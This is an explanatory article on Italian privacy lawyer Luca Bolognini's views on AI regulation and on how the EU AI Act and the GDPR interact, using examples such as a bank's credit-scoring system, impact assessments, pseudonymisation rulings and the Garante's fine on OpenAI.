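# Luca Bolognini on the EU AI Act and the GDPR

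## Luca Bolognini and the two laws

Luca Bolognini (born 1979) is an Italian privacy and data protection lawyer. He is a founding partner of ICT Legal Consulting, a law firm that advises companies on data law, and president emeritus of the Italian Institute for Privacy and Data Valorisation. Two European Union (EU) laws bear on his work on artificial intelligence (AI). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations handle information about people and has applied since May 2018. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for AI systems and models, mostly according to their risk. Before the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, Bolognini had published a short book on AI and argued publicly that the GDPR was not fully adequate to deal with it.

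### Career and professional interest

Bolognini took his law degree in Bologna, and his background is in administrative and constitutional law, the branches that deal with public power. He became president of the Institute in 2008, the year it was founded, according to text he supplied to Chambers, a publisher of lawyer rankings. Federprivacy's conference programme, *Programma Privacy Day Forum 2025* (2025), still lists him as president. Chambers' undated author note, *About Luca Bolognini*, gives his title as president emeritus, so he probably stepped down in 2025 or later.

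The Legal 500's *Luca Bolognini*, a directory profile that his law firm supplied, lists him as co-founder and shareholder of ICTLC SpA, which sells advice on data compliance, and of a cybersecurity company. He also co-chairs the international board of experts of Europrivacy, a certification scheme under the GDPR. To show that it uses personal data lawfully, a company can ask an independent body to check a particular use against the scheme's criteria and issue a certificate. He and the lawyer Enrico Pelino directed *Codice della Disciplina Privacy* (2019, second edition 2024), a commentary on the GDPR and Italian privacy law.

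Bolognini earns his living from compliance advice. In *A.I. – Artificial Insanity* (2018), he disclosed that 80 per cent of his work was for businesses. The rest went to protecting individuals, as a scholar and an adviser to European research projects rather than as a lawyer. He added that he had nothing in principle against companies that make money from people's data. It is hard to say how this interest would affect his views on a law like the AI Act, because new duties bring work to firms like his, but the clients who pay for that work would mostly prefer fewer duties.

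### His views on AI before the AI Act

The Italian publisher Rubbettino released the 2018 book on 12 July, in Italian as *Follia artificiale* and in English as *Artificial Insanity*. It is a pamphlet for general readers, full of jokes, and Bolognini called it light-hearted. It still reached some people in policy circles through an English extract sent to members of the European AI Alliance, a forum the Commission had opened that year to discuss AI policy. In November he spoke on the book's theme at the Milan stock exchange, at an event the Institute organised. Rubbettino's flyer for the event, *Robot troppo umani, umani troppo artificiali* (2018), included a question about what would become of rights and freedoms once everything was digital.

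Most of the legal argument in the pamphlet concerns responsibility. Bolognini reasoned that until now a human being, or a company with a board of human beings, could always be held responsible for an act. This would no longer be true once connected objects made their own decisions. His example was a medical system that injects a double dose of insulin because its software has confused the data. In the projects he worked on for banks, manufacturers and retailers, a long chain of companies designed, built, distributed and maintained such systems, and he admitted that he often could not tell who was liable for what.

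Bolognini worried more about the power of algorithms than about who should pay when a self-driving car causes an accident. Lawyers argued at length about liability, but he thought compulsory insurance could settle it. An algorithm that keeps a door shut enforces a rule, quite possibly one that no parliament passed. He took the image of rules that install themselves from Carlo Blengino, a criminal defence lawyer in Turin. He applied the same thought to work, where he expected AI to replace employers more than employees and staff to struggle to assert their rights against automated superiors.

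In a chapter on profiling, Bolognini separated gathering a file on a person from the later step of assigning that person to a group. He thought the grouping far more dangerous, because a government or company can violate the rights of a category much more easily than those of an individual. His example was the coloured triangles that the Nazis put on concentration camp prisoners, and he saw this history, more than the needs of the European market, as the main reason Europe has privacy law. He mocked the GDPR's definition of profiling for covering only the gathering of files. This criticism is too harsh, since the definition includes evaluating people and predicting their behaviour.

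His complaint about Article 22 of the GDPR is better supported. The article gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by machines alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Bolognini credited this rule and its predecessors with keeping robot judges out of Europe, but found it "not enough" because it does not apply to many uses of public power, from tax inspections to national security. He wanted constitutions to require that the algorithms public bodies use be transparent and accountable. Italian courts had begun to move in that direction, and he cited a 2017 ruling against a ministry that had used an opaque algorithm in a nationwide recruitment competition. He was also unwilling to rely on the good intentions of democratic governments and well-run companies because, he wrote, they make mistakes, governments can demand the data that companies hold, and a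 peaceful democracy can stop being one.

Bolognini begins the last chapter with an evening when one of his daughters' dolls, a connected toy that imitated a newborn baby, would not stop crying. The doll had no off switch and nobody could remove the battery, so he carried it into the woods and left it there overnight. This led him to demand that every AI system have an on/off button that only humans control, and at least one human "super-admin" with final authority over it. He also argued that no algorithm should ever generate public law. He called the principle the "rule of human law", an extension of the rule of law, under which even a king must obey the law.

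Parts of the AI Act resemble this demand. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system, which the Act allows only under strict conditions, be able to halt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. There is no sign that the pamphlet influenced the drafting, and the European Parliament had also suggested kill switches for robots in February 2017.

The pamphlet is a weak forecast of how AI would behave. Bolognini warned of moody, irrational machines in the early chapters and of machines without fear or conscience in the last. He noticed the contradiction and replied that robots might come to have emotions, though inhuman ones. He offered no technical evidence for either prediction, but his points about liability and Article 22 do not depend on them.

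In February 2019 he gave a more sober account of his position to the Catholic news agency AgenSir, in an interview published on a diocesan website as Diocesi di Cremona's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2019). He said protecting privacy would become a matter of dealing with algorithms, automated decisions and AI, rather than of keeping data and systems secure. He expected data protection law to become increasingly a law of AI, since it governs the data AI works on. He described the algorithms as black boxes fed with data that people do not know exists, and thought the public understood too little of the power this gave large technology companies.

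Bolognini considered the GDPR a first step and "not entirely adequate", but this time he also warned that if authorities read some of its principles too rigidly, they would outlaw any analysis of large data sets. He judged such legal fundamentalism to be as dangerous as the denial of privacy. He considered legal limits indispensable but said they must not hold back research, or Europe would fall behind the rest of the world. Asked how to strike the balance, he said that he did not have the answer. Parliament was about to appoint new members to the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, and he wanted people there who understood AI and knew the industries that develop it. He also said that giving advanced robots legal personality would be a grave error, because it would hand part of human sovereignty to an object.

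Bolognini's slides from the same year, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic systems, profiling & data protection* (2019), show which principles he had in mind. He went through the basic rules for any use of personal data in Article 5 of the GDPR and raised a question about each one.

| GDPR principle | What it requires | Where Bolognini saw the difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and fairness | People can find out how an organisation uses their data | Deep learning, secret algorithms, new data that the machine itself creates |
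| Purpose limitation | Data collected for one purpose do not serve an incompatible one | AI draws on many kinds of data and sources |
| Data minimisation | An organisation uses only the data it needs | AI works on massive volumes |
| Accuracy | Data are correct and up to date | Very fast processing and results |
| Storage limitation | An organisation keeps data no longer than necessary | Machine learning |
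| Accountability | The responsible party can prove that it complies | Objects and algorithms that decide autonomously |

He then asked whether the thousands of start-ups in Europe's incubators and universities were outlaws. In reply, he quoted the GDPR's preamble, which states that data protection is not an absolute right and that other rights, including the freedom to conduct a business, also count. Most of his remedies added to the GDPR's existing tools. He proposed that companies extend the data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires before high-risk processing, to physical harm, and that online advertisements carry labels, as food does, explaining why a user is seeing them. He also proposed automated audits and new certification schemes for smart environments. He has a stake in certification through Europrivacy, which is a reason to treat that last proposal with some caution.

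### How the GDPR and the AI Act work

The GDPR protects the people whose data an organisation processes. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, and processing means nearly anything done with it, including storage. An organisation needs a legal ground for processing, such as the person's consent or a contract. People can demand a copy of their data, corrections and in some cases deletion. National authorities such as the Garante enforce these rules and can impose fines of up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

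The GDPR places duties on the controller, who decides why and how to process personal data, and the processor, who handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the pamphlet, Bolognini explained that whoever decides whether, why and how to use other people's data is responsible for it and must be able to prove to the authorities that everything was in order. The GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor them, but he doubted how far it would reach in practice, because a German or Spanish authority would find it hard to collect a fine in Indonesia.

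The AI Act works more like the laws on the safety of lifts or toys. A manufacturer must make sure its product meets the legal requirements before selling it, keep technical documentation, and act if the product later turns out to be dangerous. The AI Act applies the same method to AI systems and imposes the heaviest duties where a system could seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. It gives people affected by a system far fewer rights than the GDPR does.

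The European Commission's stated reason for a separate law is close to what Bolognini said in 2019. According to its *AI Act* page, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision, so a rejected job applicant may be unable to tell whether the rejection was unfair, and older laws do not deal with this sufficiently. Bolognini had expected data protection law to grow into the law of AI, but the EU left the GDPR in place and added a second law.

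The AI Act also has two main roles. The provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses the system professionally. Importers and distributors have duties as well, as Bolognini and three others at his firm note in a guide to Italian law (Balboni, Bolognini and colleagues, 2025, in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*). A machine cannot hold any of these roles, so the AI Act is in line with Bolognini's view on legal personality.

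The roles in the two laws do not match one to one. Suppose a software company sells a program that ranks job applications, and a bank uses it to hire staff. The software company is the provider under the AI Act, and the bank is the deployer. The bank is also the controller of the applicants' data under the GDPR, because it decided to use them for hiring. The software company is a processor if it runs the program for the bank on its own servers. If the bank runs the program itself and the software company never handles the applications, the software company is still the provider under the AI Act but has no GDPR role for those data.

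The GDPR dates from 2016 and became applicable all at once, on 25 May 2018. The Commission has since proposed to amend it as part of the Digital Omnibus, one of the simplification measures of 19 November 2025 that Manis (2026) describes in *L'Omnibus Digitale sull'Intelligenza Artificiale*. The AI Act was proposed in April 2021, adopted on 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties were to apply in stages. The first bans on particular uses of AI took effect in February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, followed in August 2025. Most of the remaining rules were due in August 2026, and those for AI inside already regulated products in August 2027, but BitMAT's *AI Act* article reports that the EU has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Italy also has a national AI law,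 Law No. 132 of 2025, which took effect in October 2025. According to Fragala's *Italy's AI framework* (2026), it lays down general principles, rules for particular sectors and arrangements for oversight.

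## Risk categories, general-purpose models and the cost to companies

The AI Act regulates most AI according to how it is used. Face-matching software is subject to almost no requirements when it unlocks a phone for its owner. The same software must meet strict requirements if the police use it to search recorded video. The police may not use it live on the crowd in a public square, except in a few cases, such as the search for a missing person.

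Bolognini's known statements on this scheme are in guides he wrote with colleagues. A February 2025 guide by Balboni and colleagues covers it in one paragraph. The Italian chapter of the Legal 500's guide to AI law, in its July 2026 edition, goes into much more detail. That edition doesn't list the chapter's authors, but the directory's page on his firm (Legal 500) credits the chapter to Paolo Balboni, Bolognini, Davide Baldini and Jacopo Dirutigliano, possibly on the basis of an earlier edition. Both texts explain the law to clients and other lawyers. They contain few opinions, and nobody outside the firm can tell which are Bolognini's.

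### Banned practices

Article 5 prohibits a short list of uses. A company may not manipulate people with techniques they cannot notice, or exploit their age, disability or poverty, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Nobody may use AI to score people on their social behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting. The Act also bans predicting crimes from a personality profile alone and building a face database by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act bans systems that infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and it restricts live face recognition by the police.

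Balboni and colleagues confuse the last two when they give "biometric categorisation in public spaces" as an example of a banned practice. The ban on categorisation depends on the trait inferred and applies indoors as well. The rule about public spaces concerns identifying individuals.

The ban on inferring sensitive traits from biometric data addresses part of Bolognini's worry about sorting people into groups. It doesn't cover other kinds of data, so a company can still group its customers by what they buy or read, within the limits of the GDPR.

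### High-risk systems

AI counts as high-risk if it is a product such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, or a safety part of one, and the law on that product already requires an outside body to check it. The doll that Bolognini left in the woods would probably not have counted as high-risk, since its crying had nothing to do with safety.

Annex III of the Act adds a list of high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The list includes the program that ranks job applications for a bank. A provider can argue that a listed system poses no significant risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting incoming documents by type. The provider must write down its reasons and cannot use this exception for a system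 that profiles people.

The provider of a high-risk system has to identify and reduce its risks, and examine the training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination. It has to write technical documentation, build in automatic logging and give deployers enough information to interpret the results. People must be able to monitor the system and override it, and it must withstand attacks such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training data. The system must then be assessed against these requirements. The provider can do this itself for most uses on the list, while AI in regulated products goes through the outside check that the product needs anyway. The deployer has to follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system and keep the logs.

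The Legal 500 chapter includes a case about the delivery company Deliveroo, which allocated work among its riders with an algorithm called Frank. The algorithm marked down riders who missed sessions they had booked, which put those who went on strike at a disadvantage. A court in Bologna found the system unlawful and ordered Deliveroo to compensate the trade unions that had sued. Software that allocates work according to people's behaviour is now on the high-risk list if it meets the Act's definition of AI, so its provider would have to look for such effects before selling it.

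The court needed only ordinary discrimination and labour law to decide the case. This counts against the claim in the 2025 edition of the chapter (Legal 500) that traditional legal frameworks are "often ill-suited" to autonomous systems. The claim is more convincing for cases in which victims cannot see what the software did.

The AI Act also largely leaves out two of the uses of public power that Bolognini found missing from Article 22 of the GDPR. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and its preamble keeps AI for administrative tax proceedings out of the high-risk law enforcement category.

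### Transparency duties and the remaining uses

Article 50 of the AI Act requires transparency rather than safety checks. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial. People must also be told in advance if a system will try to read their emotions.

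Tosi (2025) sorts AI into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, and most summaries use the same four levels, with the transparency duties under limited risk. The scheme is useful but slightly misleading, because one system can have duties from more than one level. An emotion recognition system, for example, is high-risk, and the people it observes must also be told about it.

Article 50 does not include the explanatory label that Bolognini proposed in 2019 for advertisements, but the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 places a similar duty on online platforms.

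The Act imposes no specific duties on most other AI, such as spam filters and video games. Providers of these systems may sign voluntary codes of conduct. Since February 2025, companies have also had a general duty to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough.

| Category | Example | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Reading employees' emotions | Prohibition | February 2025 |
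| High-risk, listed uses | Ranking job applicants | Full requirements, mostly self-assessed | December 2027 |
| High-risk, in products | AI safety part of a lift | Full requirements, outside check | August 2028 |
| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Disclosure and marking | August or December 2026 |
| Other uses | Spam filters | No specific duties | – |

### General-purpose models

The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models because a model that can write poems, computer code and medical advice cannot be sorted by use. The duties in this chapter apply before anyone has chosen a use for the model. The provider must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first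 two duties.

Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU, have more duties. They must test the models, including by trying to provoke harmful behavior, and must assess and reduce the large-scale risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb estimates this figure by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the threshold. With 400 billion parameters and the same text, the result is 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The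 provider of a model above the threshold can try to show that it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing such a risk. The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computing used in training rather than danger, and better methods can produce a more capable model with less computing.

A code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

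Balboni and colleagues mention these rules only in their timetable. They wrote more about large models under the GDPR in a companion chapter on legal trends, where they discussed the fine of 15 million euros that the Garante imposed in November 2024 on OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Garante found, among other failings, that the company had no suitable legal ground for using personal data in training. The four lawyers thought the case showed the GDPR's "potential to regulate specific aspects of generative AI".

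A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026, according to the Legal 500 chapter. OpenAI had set up its EU headquarters in Ireland during the investigation, and the court held that this passed the case to the Irish authority. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, so the lawyers may still be right about what the law can do, but they have lost their main example of an authority using it that way. A dispute over which authority is responsible cannot arise under the AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, because only the Commission enforces it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

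### What compliance costs

When the Commission proposed the law in 2021, it estimated that the requirements would add 6,000 to 7,000 euros to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth about 170,000 euros. Verification would add another 3,000 to 7,500 euros. Together, these costs come to between 5 and 9 per cent of the system's value. A deployer would spend a further 5,000 to 8,000 euros a year on human oversight.

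These estimates leave out most of the cost for a company that has no quality management system. Providers of high-risk systems need one, with written procedures for design, testing and complaints. The study behind the proposal estimated that creating one would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros. A maker of medical devices already has such procedures, unlike a start-up with one product. The Act makes some allowance for small companies, which may use simplified documentation and whose fines are capped at the lower of two ceilings, while large companies face the higher. For banned practices, the ceilings are 35 million euros and 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

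Italian companies must also deal with several authorities. According to the Legal 500 chapter, the digital agency AgID accredits the bodies that check high-risk systems, and the cybersecurity agency ACN supervises the market. The Bank of Italy, the stock market regulator and the insurance regulator supervise their own sectors instead, and the Garante keeps its powers over personal data.

Damages are a separate expense. The AI Act gives injured people no right to compensation, but a new EU directive on defective products covers software and AI and makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Bolognini had looked to compulsory insurance to cover damages, but the Legal 500 chapter reports that Italy still has no insurance specifically for AI, although insurers can adapt their ordinary liability policies.

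Two of Bolognini's later books are relevant to the burden on companies. *Privacy e libero mercato digitale* (2021) deals with data protection and market rules, and *The Art of Privacy* (2022) with real and apparent compliance. Both appeared before the EU adopted the AI Act, so neither assesses the final text. The difference between real and apparent compliance matters a good deal under the Act because many providers assess themselves, and a company can complete the documentation without making its system any safer.

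In its Chambers profile, *ICT Legal Consulting* (2025), Bolognini's firm offers advice on the AI Act and promises to help clients see compliance "not as a burden, but as a catalyst for innovation". Because this is advertising, it would be unfair to treat it as his considered opinion. His 2019 warning about limits on research is a better guide to his views, though it predates the Act.

### The postponed deadlines

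Balboni and colleagues omit August 2026, the original start date for most high-risk duties, from their timetable. They also say the Act took effect on 10 August 2024. The correct date is 1 August, which Carlone (2025) gives in *L'Unione europea e l'intelligenza artificiale*, a briefing for Umbria's regional assembly.

The delay came mainly because technical standards were not ready. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves European standards bodies to define what this means for engineers. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows the official standards. Without them, each company would have had to interpret the requirements itself and risk a fine if it was wrong.

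In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties start once the standards and other aids were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. The EU chose fixed dates instead. According to BitMAT, the duties start in December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and in August 2028 for AI built into products. Systems already on the market by then are largely exempt until their design changes significantly, so the delay also increases the number of exempt systems.

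The Legal 500 chapter, written while the reform was still under way, gives the revised years but no opinion on them. The joint 2025 Chambers guide predates the proposal. Its successor, *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, updated in March 2026, deals with AI mainly through the GDPR.

Capacci, Galli and colleagues (2024) criticised the drafting in *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA*, months before the Act's adoption. They accepted that AI needed some regulation, but found the text long, tortuous and full of ambiguities, more like a law that delegates the real decisions to others. The missing standards support this last criticism.

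### Do the rules hold Europe back?

Tosi assumes that the EU cannot compete in AI and tries to win at regulation, as it did with the GDPR, whose principles Brazil, Japan, India and California have adopted in their own laws. If that is right, the weakness of European AI companies is at least as much a cause of the EU's strategy as a result of it.

Feleppa (2026) interviewed Stefano Epifani, who heads the Italian Foundation for Digital Sustainability, in August 2026 for *AI Act, Epifani*. Epifani approved of the safeguards on transparency and high-risk systems, but complained of too many rules and too little investment from Brussels. He considered the industrial gap with the United States and China the real problem. Relaxing the AI Act would do little to close that gap if European companies still lack funding.

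The Legal 500 chapter cites a Bank of Italy survey in which 32 per cent of firms with at least 20 employees were using AI tools at the start of 2026, but only about 5 per cent had integrated them intensively. The high-risk duties had not begun by then, so the cost of meeting them cannot directly explain why so few firms used AI intensively. Some firms may have held back because they expected the duties, but the most common use of generative AI in these firms was writing text, which is seldom high-risk.

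## How the AI Act and the GDPR apply to the same system

Bolognini's only known writing on how the two laws fit together is a small amount of joint work. The 2025 guide by Balboni and colleagues has a heading for the interplay between AI and data protection rules, but the text under it only refers back to the paragraph on the AI Act. In that paragraph, the four lawyers argue that the GDPR already has suitable rules for AI tools. They name the transparency duties, the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions, and the data protection impact assessment.

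In a 2018 text he wrote alone, Bolognini had called the rule on automated decisions "not enough". He may have changed his mind once the AI Act filled some of the gaps, or a colleague may have written the sentence. Clients also read a practice guide to learn which rules apply to them, so it is not a natural place to complain about missing rules.

The next edition, Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, names only the firm as its author and has a slightly longer passage on AI. In it, the firm points out that the AI Act and Italy's AI law leave data protection law unchanged, lists what companies must tell people about automated decisions, and says an AI tool will probably need an impact assessment.

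A company whose AI system falls under both laws has to comply with each in full. The AI Act mentions the GDPR more than 30 times, as Hullen notes in *Leveraging GDPR compliance*, but these references do not merge the two sets of duties. According to *EU Digital Laws* (2026), a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the two laws take different approaches to regulation. Most duties in the AI Act concern the system, while those in the GDPR concern each use of a person's data.

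### A bank that scores loan applicants

Suppose an Italian bank buys an AI system that uses income, debts and payment history to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. The GDPR already applies to this system, but credit scoring of individuals is on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the Act's main duties for it begin in December 2027.

The software company is the provider, and the bank is both deployer and controller. If the bank sells the system under its own name or modifies it substantially, it becomes a provider, with much heavier duties. If the software company keeps the applicants' data to train its next product, it becomes a controller and needs its own legal ground. In his 2019 slides, Bolognini asked who in such a chain counts as a controller or processor. The AI Act did not settle this question, because it added new roles without changing the old ones.

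The bank needs a legal ground for using the applicants' data. It can rely on needing the data to take the steps before a contract that the applicant requested by applying for a loan, or on lenders' legal duty to check whether a borrower can repay. Consent would be a poor choice because an applicant who refuses it gets no loan. The AI Act doesn't provide a legal ground, so a system can meet every requirement for high-risk AI and still be unlawful to use if the bank doesn't have one.

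The two laws conflict less over data quality than they seem to. The AI Act requires the provider to train the system on data that represent the people it will score, which often means collecting more. The GDPR's minimisation principle allows only the data the purpose requires. Bolognini listed minimisation among his difficulties in 2019, when no law specified what data an AI system needed. Companies can now cite the AI Act to argue that representative data are necessary, but the Act does not entitle them to collect whatever might turn out to be useful.

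### Automated refusals and human oversight

If the system rejects an applicant and no employee looks at the case, Article 22 of the GDPR applies. The bank may reject applicants this way only if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the applicant has explicitly consented. When it relies on the contract or consent, it must let the applicant give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

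Lawyers disagree about whether an automatic refusal is ever "necessary" for a contract, since a clerk could do the same work more slowly. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to settle this in favour of companies by letting an automated decision count as necessary even if a human could have made it.

A bank might try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee approve every score. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Having an employee confirm 998 of 1,000 recommendations without opening the files would probably not be enough to avoid Article 22.

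Bolognini's slides include a similar American case, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*, under the heading "Playing with fire in trials?" A human formally made the decision in that case too, but the judge had consulted a secret risk score when sentencing the defendant. The US Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2017.

The AI Act's human oversight duties complement Article 22 of the GDPR, but they do not require a human to decide every application. A bank could let the system refuse applicants automatically while a team monitors the overall pattern of results. This might satisfy the AI Act, but the bank would still have to meet the conditions of Article 22.

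The two laws also complement each other on explanations. Under the GDPR, a person can ask for meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision. The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a company must explain in an understandable way how it used the person's data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. The company could, for example, tell the person how a higher income would have changed the result.

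If an employee really makes the decision, this GDPR right may not apply. Manis (2026), in *Decisioni automatizzate tra GDPR e AI Act*, discusses Article 86 of the AI Act, which can still apply. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, including those in which a human takes part. An applicant who suffers a serious adverse effect can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide this right, so the bank shouldn't have to explain the same refusal under both laws.

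### The two impact assessments

The bank has to carry out a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR and a fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act. Most private companies, such as an employer that uses AI to rank job applicants, do not have to do the second assessment, but the AI Act expressly requires it for credit scoring.

| | Data protection impact assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
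|---|---|---|
| Who does it | Any controller whose processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk | Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| When | Before the processing starts | Before the first use of the high-risk system |
| Main content | Purpose of the processing, whether it is necessary and proportionate, risks and safeguards | How long and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it could harm, who oversees it and how people can complain |
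| Who receives it | The Garante, if a high risk remains despite the safeguards | The supervisor under the AI Act, which for an Italian bank is the Bank of Italy |

Much of the work for the two assessments is the same, because both describe what the system does, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Where the data protection assessment already covers a point, the AI Act's assessment only has to complement it. The bank can also use the instructions that the AI Act requires from the software company to write the data protection assessment. It could keep one file and add a chapter on affected groups, human oversight and complaints.

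The assessments overlap only partly. A scoring system might handle every applicant's data lawfully and securely and still make loans much harder to get for people in one part of a city. A careful data protection assessment would mention this, since the GDPR refers to all the rights and freedoms of individuals. But many companies concentrate on data security.

Bolognini criticised this habit in 2019, warning that processing could be "perfectly lawful, legitimate, secure but, still, not safe". He proposed a combined "Ethics & Data Protection Impact Assessment" during the design phase, but the EU chose two assessments under two laws. His version would have saved paperwork and moved the analysis earlier, when the system is easy to change. The bank in this example buys a finished product, so it can do little about the design except choose another supplier.

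### Sensitive data and the search for bias

To find out whether the system treats an ethnic minority unfairly, someone has to know which applicants belong to that minority. Suppose the bank approves 600 of 1,000 applicants from the majority (60 per cent) and 84 of 200 from the minority (42 per cent). The gap may come from differences in income or debt, so the next step is to compare applicants from the two groups whose finances are similar, which also requires data on ethnic origin.

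Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data on ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so the bank can test for bias by sex or age under the ordinary rules. It could ask people for explicit consent to use data on their ethnic origin, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse, which would distort the result.

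The aims of the two laws conflict most clearly over the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and the AI Act contains a special rule to resolve this conflict. A provider of a high-risk system may use sensitive data for this purpose if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. The provider must restrict access to the data, must not pass them on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

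The 2024 text gives this permission only to providers. The software company can test its training data, but the bank knows the actual applicants and can better see how the system treats them. In November 2025, the Commission proposed extending the permission to deployers and to AI that is not high-risk. This would help the bank, but it would also let many more companies process sensitive data.

### What pseudonymisation can do

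The bank can reduce the risk by replacing names with codes and storing the key separately. Bolognini and Camilla Bistolfi examined this technique in *Pseudonymization and impacts of Big (personal/anonymous) Data processing* (2017), an article about the change from the old EU data protection directive to the GDPR. They argued that pseudonymisation lowers the risk of re-identification and helps companies meet their duties.

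Both points appear in the GDPR's preamble in almost the same terms, so the argument was not controversial. For example, pseudonymisation counts as a security measure and can help a company that wants to reuse data for a compatible purpose. The protection is limited because a loan file without a name may still contain a postcode, a date of birth and an unusual occupation, which together can identify someone.

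Pseudonymised data remain personal data for the bank, which has the key. It was less clear whether they are personal data for a software company that receives only the coded files. The Court of Justice addressed this question in EDPS v SRB on 4 September 2025 (Corte di Giustizia UE, *Sentenza della Corte (Prima Sezione)*, 2025). An EU agency that handles failing banks had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that such data are not automatically personal for everyone. They are personal for a recipient only if it has means of identifying the people that it could reasonably be expected to use.

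The Chambers guide presents this as the most significant recent decision for Italian privacy litigation, but gives the wrong reason why the Court of Justice overturned the earlier judgment. According to the guide, the lower court had presumed that pseudonymised data are personal, when in fact it had criticised the EU's data protection supervisor for presuming this. The Court of Justice overturned its judgment on other grounds, including the duty to inform people. The agency should have told people about Deloitte when it collected their comments, whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. A bank that relied on the guide's summary could overlook that it must name the software company to its applicants.

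Elsewhere in the guide, the firm gives stricter advice on patient data. It warns medical companies that the Garante does not accept ordinary pseudonymisation as anonymisation, because clinical records are detailed and easy to link to other sources. Loan files are also detailed, so the bank would be wise to follow the same advice.

### The proposal to redefine personal data

The part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the GDPR would add the relative approach to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for a company that lacks reasonable means to identify the person, even if another company has them. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* also describes a new Article 41a, under which the Commission could set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain companies. The article is meant to keep the GDPR up to date with pseudonymisation techniques.

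Commentators disagree about how much this would change. Coraggio and Elezi (2025), in *Digital Omnibus*, see mainly clarifications and adjustments that leave the GDPR's structure intact. Di Anselmo (2026), in *Il Digital Omnibus e le principali proposte di modifica al GDPR*, asks whether the reform gradually erodes the right to data protection.

The proposal goes further than the court in one respect. Under existing case law, if a company passes data it cannot link to a person to someone who can, the data may become personal for that company too. Under the Commission's text, the data would not become personal for the company merely because a later recipient might be able to identify people. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged legislators to reject the new definition.

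The 2017 article by Bolognini and Bistolfi described a technique that makes it easier to comply with the GDPR, whereas the proposal could release the recipient of coded data from the GDPR altogether. The article therefore does not imply support for this change. The software company in the loan example might then have no duties to applicants under data protection law for the files it tests. Its duties as a provider under the AI Act would remain, because they don't depend on whether the data are personal.

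### Training data and the ChatGPT decision

The other major proposal concerns legitimate interest, a legal ground that lets a company use personal data without consent. The company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's interests do not outweigh it. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) raises the problem that a company training a model on much of the web can hardly weigh the interests of everyone whose data it collects.

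The Garante's action against OpenAI is the best-known Italian case on training data. The authority opened an investigation after a bug in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days later it temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. The conditions for lifting the ban included publishing a privacy policy (Chiara, 2025). The Garante lifted the ban in April 2023 and fined OpenAI in November 2024.

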